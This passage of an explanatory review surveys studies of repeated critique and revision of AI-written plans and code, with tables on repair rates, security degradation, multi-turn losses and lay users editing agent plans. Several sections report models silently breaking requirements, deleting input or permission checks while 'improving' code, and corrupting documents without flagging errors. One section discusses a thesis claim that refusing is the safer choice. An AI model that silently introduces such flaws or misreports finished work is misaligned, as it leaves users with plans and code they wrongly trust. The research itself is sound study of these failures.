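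The same thing could happen to the woman with the heater. She tells the model that the 30-ampere fuse is dangerous, and it restores the 15-ampere fuse. It also brings back the extension cord she had rejected, so that she can keep using both appliances. The model has fixed what she last criticised, and she may not reread the rest of the plan.

Even if a revision rarely breaks any given requirement, it can fairly often break at least one. Across five models on the DKR tasks, the best later attempt failed about 2% of the requirements that the first attempt had met. If a plan already meets 14 requirements and each independently has a 2% chance of breaking, at least one will break about a quarter of the time. The 2% figure covers only the best later attempt on each task, so it probably understates how often an ordinary revision breaks a requirement.

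Regressions are also hard for people to find. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had two annotators, one of whom specialised in code and mathematics, check repaired answers. Both said they could not rule out new errors because the answers were too detailed and covered too many subjects. The reported repair rates therefore measure how often the known fault disappeared, and some repaired answers may have contained a new one.

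### Critics who know the requirements

All of this assumes that the critic knows what is wrong. Yen and colleagues tested how much that knowledge matters by changing what the critic could see. They took the requirements that a model's first DKR attempt had failed, and counted how many of them its best later attempt met. The table combines results from five models on 30 tasks each.

| What the model received before trying again | Failed requirements repaired |
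|---|---|
| Nothing (separate attempts) | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and the news that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Criticism from a critic who did not know the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Criticism from a critic who knew the grading criteria | 73.8% |

Revising with feedback from a critic who didn't know the criteria was no more useful on average than making a fresh attempt. Claude Opus 4.7 appeared to do worse with this feedback, repairing 26.0% of failed requirements against 37.2% with fresh attempts, while Gemini 3 Flash did better (42.0% against 30.8%). Differences of this size for a single model could easily be noise. The advantage of the critic knowing the criteria was far larger and appeared for all five models.

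The critic who knew the criteria may owe part of that advantage to the style of the criticism. That critic gave Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2 direct instructions, while the uninformed critic asked them questions. The other three models got questions from both critics, and their repair rates were still 28 to 42 percentage points higher with the informed critic.

A lay user is usually closer to the uninformed critic. On this evidence, her criticism would fix about as many hidden flaws as a fresh draft would.

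The comparison with a lay user is indirect, because all the critics and graders were language models. A strong model may know more about a subject than she does, and her criticism would then help even less. But she knows things about her home, her health and her wishes that no model critic has been told. Some of the requirements were also too peculiar to guess. In one task, a strength coach for women had to turn down a member of a men's netball team and state his gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro failed five times, even with an informed critic, because it kept giving his team as the reason. By contrast, rules about household wiring are public, so an electrician would know them without seeing the grading criteria.

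### What models repair without being told

*RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap on 1,000 problems from 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem has a checklist of about ten requirements, and an answer passes only if it meets them all. This standard is strict, since a model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each requirement would pass only about 35% of the time.

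Each of the 34 models wrote an answer and could then revise it up to four times. In one condition, the model received no feedback and decided whether to keep revising. In the other, it was told which checklist items it had failed. GPT-4.1 graded the answers. The table shows the share of answers that passed for five of the models.

| Model | First answer | After revising without feedback | After revising with feedback |
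|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5 | 27.5% | 29.1% | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7% | 20.8% | 98.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 69.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4% | 1.0% | 30.1% |

The larger models could repair most of their faults but couldn't find them without help. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole checklist without saying which items it had failed, its final score rose from 31.3% to 75.8%. Small models also had trouble making repairs, and Llama 3.1 8B still failed about 70% of the problems after four rounds of precise feedback.

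Revising without feedback could also make answers worse. Between DeepSeek-R1's second and third versions, 19.1% of its graded answers went from correct to incorrect, and only 8.1% went from incorrect to correct. Most models stopped revising after three or four versions even though their answers still fell short. The fact that a model has stopped revising its plan is therefore weak evidence that the plan is finished.

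Don-Yehiya and colleagues had found that a large model repaired 86.3% of planted faults without feedback. This seems to contradict these results, but the tasks were different. Their models received credit for finding and fixing one planted mistake in an otherwise good answer, while Lee and colleagues asked models to find everything missing from their own answers. If a model leaves something out of its first draft because it lacks knowledge of the requirement, it is no more likely to include it in the second.

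In another test, Lee and colleagues gave models only half the checklist as feedback. The models fixed the items in the feedback but still did poorly on the rest. This test is perhaps the closest parallel to a user who sees only some of a plan's flaws.

The high scores in the last column of the table are an upper limit for the critique loop, because the feedback came from the same checklist the researchers used for grading. Users don't have such a list for their own plans. Requests for some kind of revision made up about 10% of the messages Lee and colleagues examined in WildChat, and some of those users asked for a better version without saying what was wrong.

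### When more information lowers success

More detailed feedback usually helped in these experiments. Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, gave four models 50 versions of the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a three-by-three grid until they are in order. The models had to produce the moves without writing or running code.

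After a failure, a model had up to three more attempts, each starting from the last valid position it had reached. The researchers compared three conditions:

- The model received the new position without any comment on its mistake.
- It also learned why it had failed, for example because it had moved a tile that wasn't next to the empty space.
- It also learned the smallest number of moves that would solve the puzzle from there.

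GPT-5-Thinking did best when its instructions included worked examples of a search method. It solved 30% of the puzzles at first and 68% after the most informative feedback. With examples of ordinary step-by-step reasoning instead, its success fell as the feedback became more informative. The same happened to GPT-5-mini, which did best, at 18%, when it received no comment. Gemini 2.5 Pro also solved 18% without any comment, and scored the same with the most informative feedback and the search examples.

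Schepanowski and Ling did not establish why more information sometimes hurt. Each of the 50 puzzles counts for two percentage points, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and some might have done much better by writing a short search program. Still, the results show that a true statement about a failed plan does not always help a model repair it. The smallest number of moves, for instance, gives the distance to the goal but not which tile to slide.

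Pointing out an illegal move often led to another. In one run, GPT-5-mini made 13 legal moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. After the researchers told it which tile, it made six legal moves and then made the same kind of mistake with a different tile. It solved the puzzle on the next attempt. The feedback identified each illegal move, but the underlying problem was that the model kept losing track of the board.

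The researchers then ruled out illegal moves by listing the legal ones at every turn and asking the model to pick one. None of the four models solved a single puzzle. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position every time, and GPT-5-mini usually wandered until it reached the 50-move limit. Even with the list, a model still has to find a sequence of moves that leads to the goal.

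## What changes over many rounds

A single revision can fix one flaw and introduce another. Over ten rounds these changes add up, but differently for flaws the user can see and criticise than for hidden ones.

### An illustrative model of the loop

A small model shows how this could play out. The numbers are hypothetical, so only the pattern matters. Let V(t) be the average number of visible flaws after t rounds, and H(t) the average number of hidden ones:

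V(t+1) = (1 − d·r) · V(t) + b

H(t+1) = H(t) + h

Here d is the chance that the user notices a given visible flaw, and r is the chance that the revision repairs a flaw she has noticed. Each revision adds an average of b new visible flaws and h new hidden ones.

Suppose the first draft has four visible flaws and one hidden flaw. The user notices half the visible flaws in each round (d = 0.5), and the model repairs 80% of those (r = 0.8), so each round removes 40% of the visible flaws. Each revision also adds 0.2 visible flaws and 0.1 hidden ones.

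| Rounds | Visible flaws | Hidden flaws | Total | Hidden share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 20% |
| 1 | 2.60 | 1.1 | 3.70 | 30% |
| 2 | 1.76 | 1.2 | 2.96 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.4 | 2.35 | 59% |
| 6 | 0.66 | 1.6 | 2.26 | 71% |
| 8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 2.36 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 2.0 | 2.52 | 79% |

The total number of flaws falls for six rounds and then rises. Another round lowers the total only if it removes more visible flaws than it adds of both kinds combined, so V(t) must be above (b + h) / (d·r), which is 0.75 in this example. The plan has 0.77 visible flaws after five rounds, which is enough for the sixth round to help, but only 0.66 after six.

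The user's experience improves much more than the plan does. She notices an average of two flaws in the first draft but only 0.33 after six rounds, when she usually finds nothing wrong. By then, the plan has 60% more hidden flaws than the first draft.

In this example, six rounds of criticism still remove more than half of all the flaws. But this total gives every flaw equal weight. If a hidden flaw did ten times as much harm as a visible one, the expected harm would be lowest after a single round.

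In the model, the user is equally attentive in every round and learns nothing about the subject, and a small revision adds as many flaws as a large one. Real users tire, but they can also learn between rounds. A user who reads about fuses, for example, can then see some flaws that were hidden from her.

The most important assumption is that revisions never remove hidden flaws. If each revision also removed 10% of them, the number of hidden flaws would stay at one, and the total number of flaws would fall every round towards 1.5. Hidden flaws would still make up a growing share of the total, but continuing would not make the plan worse. A long loop therefore does harm only if revisions add hidden flaws faster than they remove them.

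### Security in code that a model keeps revising

Computer code is a good test case because researchers can count its vulnerabilities, the weaknesses an attacker could exploit. A vulnerable program usually runs normally, so a user without security training has no reason to suspect a problem.

Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025), in *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, started with ten C and Java programs in which neither scanning software nor experts had found a vulnerability. They asked GPT-4o to improve each program ten times, each time starting from its previous version. They did this with four kinds of request, which produced 400 versions, and checked every version with scanners and by hand.

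| Request | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| Add features | 158 | 29 |
| Make it more efficient | 124 | 37 |
| "Improve" it, without details | 67 | 14 |
| Make it more secure | 38 | 7 |

The average version had 2.1 vulnerabilities in the first rounds, 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three. Judging by these averages, the growth seems to have slowed, although Shukla and colleagues describe it as accelerating.

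Many of the changes fulfilled the request. In one program, GPT-4o made memory handling faster in the first round by removing the check that kept data within its allotted space. In another, a vague request for improvement led it to simplify the database queries, which removed the protection against attackers inserting their own commands. More complex versions also tended to have more vulnerabilities.

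When asked to improve security, GPT-4o made a net improvement in 27% of rounds, mostly among the first three, when it added missing input checks and better error handling. In later rounds, it added unnecessary layers of encryption or replaced standard security functions with faulty ones of its own. A user who keeps asking "is it safe now?" could get similar results, because the model may add something even when nothing obvious is left to fix.

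The study's design exaggerates the damage because the starting programs had no known vulnerabilities, so the count could only stay at zero or rise. An ordinary first draft has flaws that a revision might remove. Starting from zero also makes the study's headline figure, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, hard to interpret. In part of their analysis, the researchers treated the 400 versions as separate programs, even though each set of ten came from the same starting program. This makes the results look more certain than they are.

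Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), in *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, ran a similar test on 24 Python and Java programs, some of which already had vulnerabilities and so could improve. They again used four kinds of request, which gave 96 chains of ten revisions. With GPT-4o, 43.7% of the chains ended with more vulnerabilities than they started with, according to Semgrep, a program that scans code for known dangerous patterns. The share was 52.8% for requests to add features and 28.6% for requests to strengthen security.

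Small differences between these figures mean little. Each kind of request should account for 24 chains, so the four reported rates should average 43.7%, but they average 41.0%.

The effect was much smaller when the researchers tested other models and counted only serious vulnerabilities. The number of serious vulnerabilities rose in 10.5% of revision chains with GPT-5-Nano, 6.2% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.2% with DeepSeek-V3, but the average number hardly changed for Sonnet and fell slightly for DeepSeek.

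Both studies show that revisions can add dangerous flaws that nobody asked for, but their percentages don't estimate how often a critique loop harms a plan. The requests were scripted and did not depend on what the model had just written, and no person criticised the code between rounds. A developer who saw the missing memory check could have asked the model to restore it. The models are also old by now.

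Shukla and colleagues recommend that a developer review the code after at most three automatic rounds. The advice is sensible, but they didn't test it.

### When a scanner approves each revision

An obvious remedy is to scan each revision and reject it if it adds a vulnerability. Chen and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-Nano. A scanner recognises only the patterns in its rules, so they also had Claude Opus 4.5 review the code before the first round and after the last for damage the scanner might miss, such as a deleted safety check. The table shows how many chains ended worse by each measure.

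| Protection during the ten rounds | More serious vulnerabilities (scanner) | More hidden security defects (AI reviewer) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.5% | 12.5% |
| Security advice in the request | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| Scanner must approve | 0% | 20.8% |
| Program must pass its tests | 10.4% | 22.9% |
| Scanner and tests | 0% | 12.5% |
| Full SCAFFOLD-CEGIS method | 0% | 2.1% |

By design, the scanner column shows 0% wherever the scanner had a veto, but the AI reviewer found additional defects in up to a fifth of those chains. In one case, the model was asked to simplify the code and deleted a function that checked users' input. The remaining code matched none of the scanner's patterns. In another, the model was asked for an administrator shortcut and created a path around the permission checks.

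The researchers suggest that the scanner made things worse because the model treated its approval as proof of safety and attempted larger changes. Their data doesn't support this explanation, since the model added and deleted about as many lines with the scanner (71,348) as without it (71,998). The increase could also be chance, since it amounts to about 20 of 96 chains instead of 12 (p is about 0.12 if the chains are independent). With both the scanner and tests, the rate of hidden damage was 12.5%, the same as with no protection. The safer conclusion is that the scanner didn't reduce hidden damage.

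The full method did reduce it. Before each round, one AI agent lists the parts of the program that protect it, such as input and permission checks. A second agent writes the revision. A third accepts it only if the program passes its tests, the scanner finds nothing new, the change is not too large and the protective parts are still there. A fourth records why revisions failed so that the next attempt can avoid the same mistakes. If the attempts keep failing, the program stays as it was.

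Only about two of the 96 chains ended with more hidden defects, a result that is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the method rejected 39% of revisions and completed only 77% of the requested changes. The count of hidden defects also depends on another language model's judgement, although people confirmed three example cases.

A lay user could keep a protected list by writing down the precautions in a plan and checking after each revision that they are still there. She can only list precautions she recognises, so the list wouldn't help with one that was missing from the start.

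### New requests that conflict with old ones

Damage can also build up in parts of a program unrelated to security. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 542 small programming tasks. After writing a first version, the model received seven scripted requests in the same conversation, for example to make the program reject invalid input, accept more kinds of input or run faster. Each request included an instruction to preserve what already worked. The researchers repeated the task's original tests after every round.

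Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of the tasks lost some behaviour that had been correct. GPT-4o's average test score fell from 90.2% to 72.4%, and the small Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 76.1% to 31.6%. For five of the six models, the largest loss came in the second or third round. Scores sometimes recovered a little afterwards, but only briefly.

Four of the researchers then classified the causes of 384 failures. Forgetting or overwriting an earlier requirement caused 21.1% of them, and conflicts between new code and earlier requirements caused 55.7%. The most common conflict was a new safety check that rejected input the program was supposed to accept. A plan can fail in the same way if a user asks for more safety and the revision adds a precaution that makes an earlier step impossible.

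When the researchers repeated all earlier requirements in each request, DeepSeek-V3's score still fell 11.1 percentage points from the first round, compared with 11.8 without reminders. This small difference suggests that forgetting requirements was not the main cause of the decline. The final score was higher with reminders (80.1%) than without them (75.8%), but the model's first versions also happened to be better in that run.

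Rerunning the tests after each revision worked better. If the score had fallen, the model received the last correct version and tried again. This limited DeepSeek's loss to 3.2 points and improved Llama's final score, but only to 47.3%. These figures are optimistic because the same tests triggered the second attempt and determined the final score. A plan for a home or a diet rarely comes with such tests.

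### Requirements spread over a conversation

Users often tell the model what they need bit by bit. The woman with the heater asked how to stop the outages, then explained that she needed both appliances at once, and later added that a trailing cord was a hazard.

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) measured how well 15 models performed when they received instructions in pieces. They split 600 complete instructions into short messages. For example, a problem about how long a boy needs to make 60 snowballs became a general question, followed by messages about his speed, his target and how fast the snowballs melt. A language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. The conversation ended when the tested model answered correctly or the pieces ran out, so the model could try more than once.

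When models received an instruction in pieces over several messages, their scores were 39% lower on average than when they received it all at once. The wording of the pieces wasn't the main reason, because models that received all the pieces as a list in one message kept 95% of their original performance. In a smaller test with two models, splitting an instruction into just two messages clearly lowered scores.

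The models could still do the tasks. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times and found that the best results were only 16% worse than with complete instructions. But the gap between the best and worst results more than doubled, to about 50 points on a 100-point scale, so two people who reveal the same requirements in a conversation could get answers of very different quality.

One cause was that models proposed full answers too early and filled the gaps with assumptions. They then relied on those answers even after new information contradicted them. They also gave more weight to the first and last messages than to those in between. In a long critique loop, the model may therefore be most likely to overlook a constraint that the user mentioned once in the middle.

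The table shows how well reminders worked, using average scores on four kinds of task.

| How the model received the instruction | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Complete, in one message | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| All pieces in one message | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| One piece per message | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| One new piece per message, repeating all earlier pieces | 65.3 | 61.8 |
| One piece per message, then a summary of all pieces at the end | 76.6 | 66.5 |

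A final summary recovered about half of the loss. A single message with all the pieces did much better, probably because the model had no earlier wrong answers to build on. After many rounds, a user may therefore get better results by starting a new conversation with all her requirements in one message. This can restore constraints that got lost along the way, but it can't add ones she never knew about.

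Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* that models lose performance because they misunderstand what users intend, not because they lack ability. Their method for addressing these misunderstandings significantly reduced the loss. Training can also help. *Found in Conversation* (2026) again measured drops of at least 31% on mathematics problems, then had models teach themselves to handle instructions split across messages. This recovered 75–100% of the loss, but the smallest model became worse at answering instructions given all at once.

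The problem persisted in September 2026, when *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested systems that look up documents before answering. These systems were less accurate and less reliable when a question was split across several messages. But at least one model kept nearly all of its performance, and combining the conversation into one request removed the whole loss for some search methods. The 39% figure therefore shouldn't be applied to every current model.

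Performance declines similarly on real follow-up questions. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which used patients' own questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. Some of this drop may be because follow-up questions are harder to answer.

### Repeated edits to the same document

Starting a new conversation doesn't help much if the user pastes in an old plan that already contains mistakes. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured how such mistakes build up. It tested 19 models on real documents from 52 fields, including accounts, recipes and computer code. The models made each edit in a new session, so long conversations could not have caused the mistakes.

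The edits came in reversible pairs. A model might split an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merge them back into one file in date order. A perfect model would reproduce the original, so any difference in content is an error. Software compared the contents and ignored harmless differences, such as 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g. The table shows how much of the original remained for five of the models.

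| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |

Even the three best models lost about a quarter of the content on average. The errors were few but severe, and nothing in the output marked them. In a plan, such an error could change a dose or a fuse rating in a step the user had already checked.

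A short trial would not have predicted these results. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost equal after two edits, but Kimi preserved far more after 20. Giving four of the models tools for reading, writing and running files lowered their scores by an average of six points, although the researchers used only a basic set of tools.

GPT-5.4 lost 5.7 points in the first two edits and only 0.6 in the last two, so the damage did not grow at a constant rate. The researchers had to reuse edits because most documents had fewer than ten pairs, so later edits may often have damaged the same parts again. The constant h in the illustrative model is therefore a simplification, and hidden flaws may accumulate fastest in the early rounds.

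Of the 19 models, 17 edited Python code without loss. The earlier coding studies differed in that their requests made lasting changes to what a program did, and most of their models were older. Models generally did worse on documents other than code, and plans in ordinary language may be closer to those. But a critique loop seldom needs 20 large reorganisations, and a request to change one step gives the model less opportunity to damage the rest. No one reviewed the documents between edits, and newer models have come out since.

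### Refining an agent's plan after each attempt

More rounds can also make a plan better, especially when each round brings new evidence about what works. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) tested this with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each agent attempted every task three times. A language model then compared the successful and failed attempts and wrote a plan for the next three. After those, it refined the plan.

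The researchers counted a task as reliably solved only if all three attempts succeeded.

| Agent's model | Before any plan | With the first plan | With the refined plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 57.6% | 61.8% | 65.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.3% | 63.2% | 66.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 38.2% | 43.5% | 42.4% |

GPT-5 improved in both rounds, and its overall gain was statistically significant. Sonnet became significantly less reliable with the first plan, then recovered most of the loss with the refined one. Kimi improved only with the first plan.

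The researchers suspect that Sonnet did worse because it often solves tasks by writing code, which can change things that don't appear on the screen. The model that wrote the feedback may have missed those changes. Chance could also explain part of the drop. Tasks that Sonnet had solved in all three attempts received no feedback, so the first plan can't explain why it later failed some of them.

Clearer instructions at the start helped GPT-5 more than two rounds of refinement. Rewriting the instructions to state exactly what counted as success raised its share of reliably solved tasks from 45.4% to 57.6%. For Kimi, feedback during the task helped more. With the original instructions, it reliably solved 35.7% of tasks. This rose to 49.6% when it could retry up to five times and was told only that it had failed, and to 63.4% when a simulated user also explained how its result differed from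 what the task required.

These agents had help that a person at home usually lacks. The feedback used to refine the plans came with correct information about which attempts had succeeded, and the simulated user had access to information from the grading.

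## Studies of lay users correcting plans

Studies with scripted requests and simulated users show how a model revises a plan, but real people may overlook a flaw, misread a step or introduce an error into a part that was correct. The people who test planning tools are also often unusually sceptical. He and colleagues report that the 13 lab employees who tried the AMBIPOM prototype rated their trust in language models' answers at 3.6 on a seven-point scale and their habit of checking those answers at 5.3.

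### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested a broader group. The researchers recruited 347 adults through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, and analysed the results of 248 after excluding the rest, mostly for failing attention checks. Participants worked with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo, already an old model when the paper appeared. For each of six tasks, the agent wrote a plan, then carried it out in a simulation, so no participant's own money or holiday was at stake. Participants earned a small bonus for every top-quality plan and every correct result.

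The researchers varied whether people could edit the plan and whether they could supervise the agent's actions, which gave four groups:

- 63 people left both the plan and the actions to the agent.
- 61 people could edit the plan but not supervise the actions.
- 64 people could supervise the actions but not edit the plan.
- 60 people could do both.

Editors could add, delete, reword or split steps by hand, but the model did not rewrite the plan in response. Supervisors saw each action before the agent took it and could approve it, type feedback so that the agent proposed another, or choose the action themselves. They could also have a step repeated if they disliked the result, but nobody could return to the plan once execution had begun. The study therefore included a critique loop for single actions but not for whole plans. Even for single actions, people typed feedback less often (254 times)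 than they chose the action themselves (445 times).

The agent turned each main step of a plan into exactly one action, such as a single purchase of currency, so a main step that contained two actions would lose one of them. A tutorial taught all participants how to use the system.

The researchers rated each plan from 1 to 5, where 5 meant it covered the whole request in all necessary detail. The agent's original plans were flawed in three tasks and perfect in the other three. The table shows the ratings before and after editing, with a range where the two groups of editors differed. It also compares how often the task ended correctly when people left everything to the agent and when they could edit and supervise.

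| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Original rating | Rating after editing | Correct results, agent alone | Correct results, editing and supervising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one step | 2.0 | 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 13% |
| Pay off a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | A last step that the agent had no action for | 3.0 | 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 52% |
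| Set alarms | None | 5.0 | 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 82% |
| Book flights | None | 5.0 | 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 5.0 | 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 22% |

Editing lowered the average rating from 3.8 to between 3.6 and 3.7. All three perfect plans got worse, and only the currency plan improved. The reported decline may be slightly too small because the researchers excluded four people who had produced more than three low-quality plans. Only someone who edited the plans could have produced that many, since just one of the original plans was low-quality.

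Editing also reduced the total number of perfect plans. The 121 editors started with 363 perfect plans. He et al. counted 717 perfect plans across the whole study, including 381 from people who couldn't edit. That leaves 336 for the editors, so their changes destroyed at least 27 more perfect plans than they created.

Editors used the delete button 394 times, more than the buttons for adding and splitting steps combined. Some participants found the plans too detailed. Balepur and colleagues had also found that people tend to choose shorter plans, but here the extra steps often covered actions the agent needed to take.

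### How an edit breaks a good plan

The alarm task shows how this can happen. The user wanted an alarm at 7:30 every weekday morning, except that Thursday's should move to 8:00 in the evening. The agent's plan had three main steps:

1. Set an alarm for 7:30 a.m. from Monday to Friday.
2. Cancel the 7:30 a.m. alarm on Thursday.
3. Set a new alarm for 8:00 p.m. on Thursday.

In a hypothetical edit, a participant deletes the second step because she thinks it is redundant. On her phone, changing an alarm's time replaces the old time, so she expects the third step to do the same. The plan still looks complete. The agent then creates the weekday alarm and the Thursday evening alarm but never cancels the one on Thursday morning, so it rings at 7:30 on the day she wanted to sleep in.

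She misunderstands how the alarm software works, and nothing in the plan corrects her. The agent follows the edited plan without asking why the step is missing.

When the agent carried out plans unsupervised, editing reduced the share of correct results in this task from 95% to 75%. When people could supervise the agent's actions, the share fell from 89% to 82%. Supervision probably let some editors fix problems their edits had caused. Their edited plans were also better before the agent carried them out, scoring 4.8 against 4.3 for editors who couldn't supervise, although both groups had the same editing tools. The editors who supervised may have learned from earlier tasks how the agent turned steps into actions, but the researchers did not test this.

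In the currency task, users needed to split one step in two, which the software let them do with a button. Without the split, the agent bought the euros but never sold the dollars, so the original plan failed every time. Only 10–13% of the people who could edit the plan ended with a correct result. The average still improved because the original plan left so much room for improvement.

The last step in the repair task was to send the user the reservation number, but the agent had no action for sending it, so it could book the same repair a second time. Deleting that step would have helped, but a deletion would ruin the alarm plan. Someone who judges a step only by whether it seems necessary can't tell the two cases apart.

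### Trust in the flawed plans

Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a person trusted a plan rated 5 or distrusted one rated lower. In the tasks with flawed original plans, only 3% to 27% of people had calibrated trust, depending on the task and group. In the other three tasks, 75% to 97% did.

The participants who couldn't edit plans all saw the same six, so signal detection measures can be calculated from their answers. They trusted nearly all the plans, distrusting on average about 13% of the flawed ones and about 13% of the perfect ones. Their sensitivity (d′), or ability to tell flawed plans from perfect ones, was therefore about zero.

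The researchers' definition makes some of this trust look worse than it was, and some better. Trusting the credit card plan counted as a mistake because the plan was rated 3, although the agent alone reached the right result 78% of the time. The Japan plan was rated 5, so trusting it counted as correct, although the agent alone got the trip right only 6% of the time. The currency task is a clearer case because its unedited plan never worked, yet 80–89% of the people who couldn't change it trusted it.

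Editing did not make trust more accurate in any task, and it made trust less accurate in the alarm task. It made people less confident in the plans and increased the mental effort they reported, but their doubts did not help them identify the bad plans. People with more experience with automatic assistants trusted the agent more and were slightly worse at judging whether its final result was right, though the correlation was weak (−0.20).

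### When a good plan still ends badly

Across all six tasks, the agent working alone got 54% of results right. People who could edit and supervise got 56%, those who could only supervise got 53%, and those who could only edit got 47%. None of these differences was statistically significant.

One reason is that the agent often failed to carry out a perfect plan. Of the 717 tasks with a top-rated plan, 235 ended with a wrong result. In about half of those failures, the agent chose the right action but filled in a wrong detail. In nearly all the others, it failed to produce a valid action. Even a person who judged every plan correctly would therefore have approved plans that failed about a third of the time. This share is specific to the study, because newer agents should carry out plans more accurately than GPT-3.5-turbo did.

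The trip to Japan gives the best result for human feedback. The user had listed places to visit and asked to see the deer park in Nara on 4 October. The agent planned several itineraries, then usually selected one that didn't match the request, which the participant could catch by comparing the two. Supervising the actions significantly raised the share of correct trips, from 6% to 23%, and editing the plan beforehand added nothing. Still, more than three-quarters of the supervised trips were wrong.

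He and colleagues conclude that people helped more consistently when they supervised the actions than when they edited the plan. They suggest two changes that the study did not test. The first is to show users the action that each step would trigger while they are still editing. In the alarm example, the user would have seen the cancellation disappear from the list of actions. The second is a trial run before the user decides whether to intervene. One participant, who admitted mostly leaving the default plans alone because "they looked fine", asked for a similar cycle of planning, testing and returning to the plan.

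The results may understate how well people can correct their own plans. Participants were correcting trips and payments that the researchers had invented, so they had no preferences of their own to add and little reason to care whether an alarm rang. Several flaws also involved rules peculiar to the agent. Someone planning her own holiday knows far more about what would spoil it. On the other hand, the original requests were unusually complete, and a real user might forget to mention the date of the deer park visit.

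### Beginners instructing a robot

In *Navigating Task Complexity*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Dicke (2026) had 226 people write instructions for a robot that had to cross a grid without hitting obstacles. The participants were new to instructing robots through a language model, but they were not typical lay users, since all of them were master's students in robotics or mechanical engineering. Dicke describes them as closer to a best case, because people with strong spatial skills tend to navigate robots better.

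In the first task, the robot had to visit three checkpoints in any order. Students saw the map, typed an instruction on their phones and sent it to two Google models. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite answered immediately, while Gemini 2.5 Pro reasoned before answering. Each model either listed the grid squares for the robot to visit or refused. A program then checked the route for collisions and other violations. Some students worked in pairs or groups, so Dicke counted instructions rather than people.

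| Outcome in the first task | Flash-Lite, no reasoning | 2.5 Pro, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Route reached every checkpoint without a violation | 22.0% | 51.5% |
| Route included a collision | 61.0% | 31.7% |
| Model refused to produce a route | 4.1% | 5.1% |

The reasoning model caused about half as many collisions as the other model. Reasoning may not fully explain the difference, because the models also differed in other ways, including their generation. It is also unclear whether both models received the same instructions. The thesis says in its results section that they did, but says in its limitations section that students may have written differently for each model.

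Dicke concludes that the reasoning model preferred to refuse when a task exceeded its abilities. The figures for the first task don't support this, since the model was about six times as likely to produce a route with a collision as to refuse. The scoring system also favoured risky routes over refusals. Every route started with 1,000 points and lost 150 for a collision, so an otherwise perfect route with one collision scored 850, while a refusal scored zero. Students aiming for the top of the leaderboard had good reason to prefer such a route to a refusal, although Dicke considers refusing safer.

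The second and third tasks used only the reasoning model. The second required visiting the checkpoints in a fixed order without visiting any square twice, and the third added a fourth checkpoint. Dicke also compared instructions that listed much of the route, including at least three coordinates, to instructions that stated only the goal and the rules. The table combines the thesis's success rates with the relative success of each style. The share of routes that broke a rule is the remainder after subtracting successes and refusals.

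| Task | All instructions: success | All instructions: refused | All instructions: broke a rule | Success when the user gave a route | Success when the user gave only the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three checkpoints, any order | 51.5% | 5.1% | 43.4% | 47% | 52% |
| Three checkpoints, fixed order | 33.7% | 5.1% | 61.2% | 39% | 34% |
| Four checkpoints, fixed order | 22.0% | 15.9% | 62.1% | 35% | 15% |

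Whether the student or the model worked out the route made little difference on the easy task. On the hardest task, instructions that included a route succeeded more than twice as often as those that didn't. But the students chose whether to write out a route, so those who did may have been better at the task. Instructors had also shown them examples between tasks and advised them to give spatial hints.

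Phrases such as "I made a mistake" in the model's written reasoning were a possible warning sign. Dicke counted them on the hardest task and found that the model succeeded in 94.6% of runs with no such phrase, 58.0% of runs with one and 7.1% of runs with three. A user could notice these phrases without being able to check the route. But longer reasoning has more room for them, and the pattern comes from one model and one kind of puzzle. The model did not reliably solve the hardest task even when allowed to reason for longer.

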